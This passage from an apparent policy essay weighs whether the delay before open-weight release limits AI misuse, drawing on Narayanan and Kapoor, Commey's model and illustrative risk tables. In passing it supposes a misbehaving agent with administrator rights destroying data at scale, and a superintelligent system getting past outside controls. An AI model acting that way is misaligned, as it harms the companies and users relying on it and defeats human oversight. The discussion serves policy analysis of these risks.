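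Physical limits are harder to get around with software. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skill that written instructions don't convey. Narayanan and Kapoor propose better screening of DNA orders and tracking of dangerous materials, which would also work against attackers who don't use AI.

External limits can still weaken as capability rises. A fraud filter designed for human criminals may miss fraud by an AI system that tests thousands of variations. A clerk who would refuse a clumsy request may agree to a skilful one. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, every safeguard that depends on a person refusing becomes weaker.

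Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly because companies need years to reorganise their work around it. They point out that this delay doesn't protect anyone from attackers, who don't have to wait for organisations to adapt, and they expect trouble for poorly defended schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Outside limits are therefore strongest at institutions such as large banks, which have money and long experience of fraud, and weakest at many places where a failure could kill people.

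### Stronger models for defenders

A lag also gives defenders with access to the best closed models better tools than attackers who rely on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor find a precedent in fuzzers, programs that search for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Anyone can download fuzzers, which have long found flaws at a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

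The precedent is encouraging but incomplete. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that computer worms upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping and search sites. A list of flaws is also of little use to a small hospital that has nobody to fix them.

A shorter lag reduces the advantage of defenders who have the best closed models, but it gives a better model to those who don't. In Commey's model, publication adds more to ordinary defenders than to sophisticated attackers if

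usefulness to defenders / usefulness to attackers > e^(−(λₛ − λ_d)t)

where λₛ and λ_d are the yearly rates at which sophisticated attackers and defenders find substitutes, and t is the time in years. With Commey's rates of 0.95 and 0.70, the right side is about 0.78 after one year. A published model would thus add more for defenders if it were at least 78 per cent as useful to them as to these attackers. The comparison leaves out unskilled attackers, who gain the most from publication. It also measures added capability, and a given amount may do more harm in an attacker's hands than good in a defender's.

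### Is a level of capability dangerous in itself?

The argument's conclusion is about "a given level of capability", but how dangerous that level is may change before a model that has it can be downloaded. Suppose a closed model can find 100 serious flaws in a widely used program. If defenders use it to find and fix them all, an equally capable model published six months later will find nothing new in that program. Most of the danger is gone, because the danger depends on what defenders can do and have already done.

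Other dangers depend more on what a model can do than on how far it trails the frontier. Human bodies can't be patched like software, and a new vaccine takes time to develop, make and distribute. If a model could help a novice cause a pandemic, a better closed model in a government laboratory would offset only part of the danger. The same is partly true of hacking wherever nobody can replace old equipment.

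Commey's model includes both kinds of harm. One grows with the gap between attackers' and defenders' capability, and faster than the gap itself. The other is a one-time loss from releasing an AI model that nobody can recall, which a smaller gap doesn't reduce. Commey has to assume the size of that loss, and someone who believes it could be catastrophic will favour withholding an AI model even when defenders would benefit from its release.

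The lag can be long enough to deal with relative dangers if defenders use it well. Losing the developer's limits matters much more for absolute dangers, because stronger models elsewhere can't make up for that loss.

### Three hard cases

Suppose first that the lag is zero and outside controls are strict. Anyone can download every new model the day it is released, while banks check every unusual payment, DNA suppliers screen every order and organisations fix their software promptly. Anyone determined to avoid the developer's limits can do so, but even with the best model they still can't get money or materials without passing the outside controls.

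On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, this world could be reasonably safe. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a superintelligent system to find a way past the controls, whether its weights were open or closed. The length of the lag doesn't settle their disagreement. Evidence on it would have to come from testing models against defended systems, and AISI's simulated networks, for example, don't yet have active defenders.

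Now suppose that the lag is two years, but thousands of companies give one developer's closed model administrator rights and nobody reviews what it does. The developer could impose limits but fears losing customers. A single fault, or one successful attack on the model, could then affect all the companies at once. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar danger, in which a misbehaving agent that controls almost every consumer device destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They compare the risk of relying on one model to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

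A long lag gives no protection here, and might make things worse if it left customers with no good alternative to the leading model. Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets and regulators to punish careless companies. They cite self-driving cars, where Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. But they admit this hasn't worked for social media, where it is hard to prove what caused a harm. AI agents that make many small decisions inside companies could easily resemble social media more than cars.

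Finally, if one use of a capability could be catastrophic, any finite lag only delays the first day someone could use it without the developer's limits. The delay still has some value. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each year the capability is downloadable carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that outside defences, once ready, cut this to 0.2 per cent. The table gives the chance of catastrophe within ten years of the closed release, ignoring any danger from the closed model itself.

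| Lag | No outside defences | Defences ready six months after the closed release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 2.9% |
| Six months | 17.5% | 1.9% |
| Two years | 14.9% | 1.6% |

With no defences, even a two-year lag removes less than a fifth of the risk. With defences that take six months to build, a six-month lag removes about a third of the remaining risk, because nobody has the model before the defences are ready. A longer lag adds little more. If the defences could never work, nothing would help unless every developer withheld the model permanently. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

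The calculation also assumes that the danger starts when the model is downloaded. If the closed system could cause a catastrophe, the first dangerous use might happen inside the developer's laboratory, before N begins. Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about this possibility, and a longer lag would do nothing to prevent it.

### Who would have to set the remaining limits

With the adjustments above, the argument from the lag holds for limits that developers set. Refusals, monitoring and bans can delay misuse and discourage casual attackers, but they can't permanently separate a capability from the power to use it once comparable weights are public. A lasting separation requires limits that someone other than the developer sets and that work even if the model's holder doesn't cooperate.

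The argument can't establish whether those people will act. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that controlling AI without aligning it is possible and doesn't seem particularly hard. That is plausible for a company that controls its own deployment. Protecting society from other people's deployments is harder, because legislators, agencies, hospitals, software makers and many others must act. In their 2026 follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor are less optimistic about protecting society and call American policy on resilience underwhelming so far. They also explain that governments prefer restrictions on AI companies because the executive branch can impose them alone.

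Wider access to open models could help some of these people defend themselves, and Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour it. But they acknowledge that it could also make a superintelligent system harder to control, if one were possible. They therefore want governments to be ready to change course, although nobody can recall weights that have been published by then.
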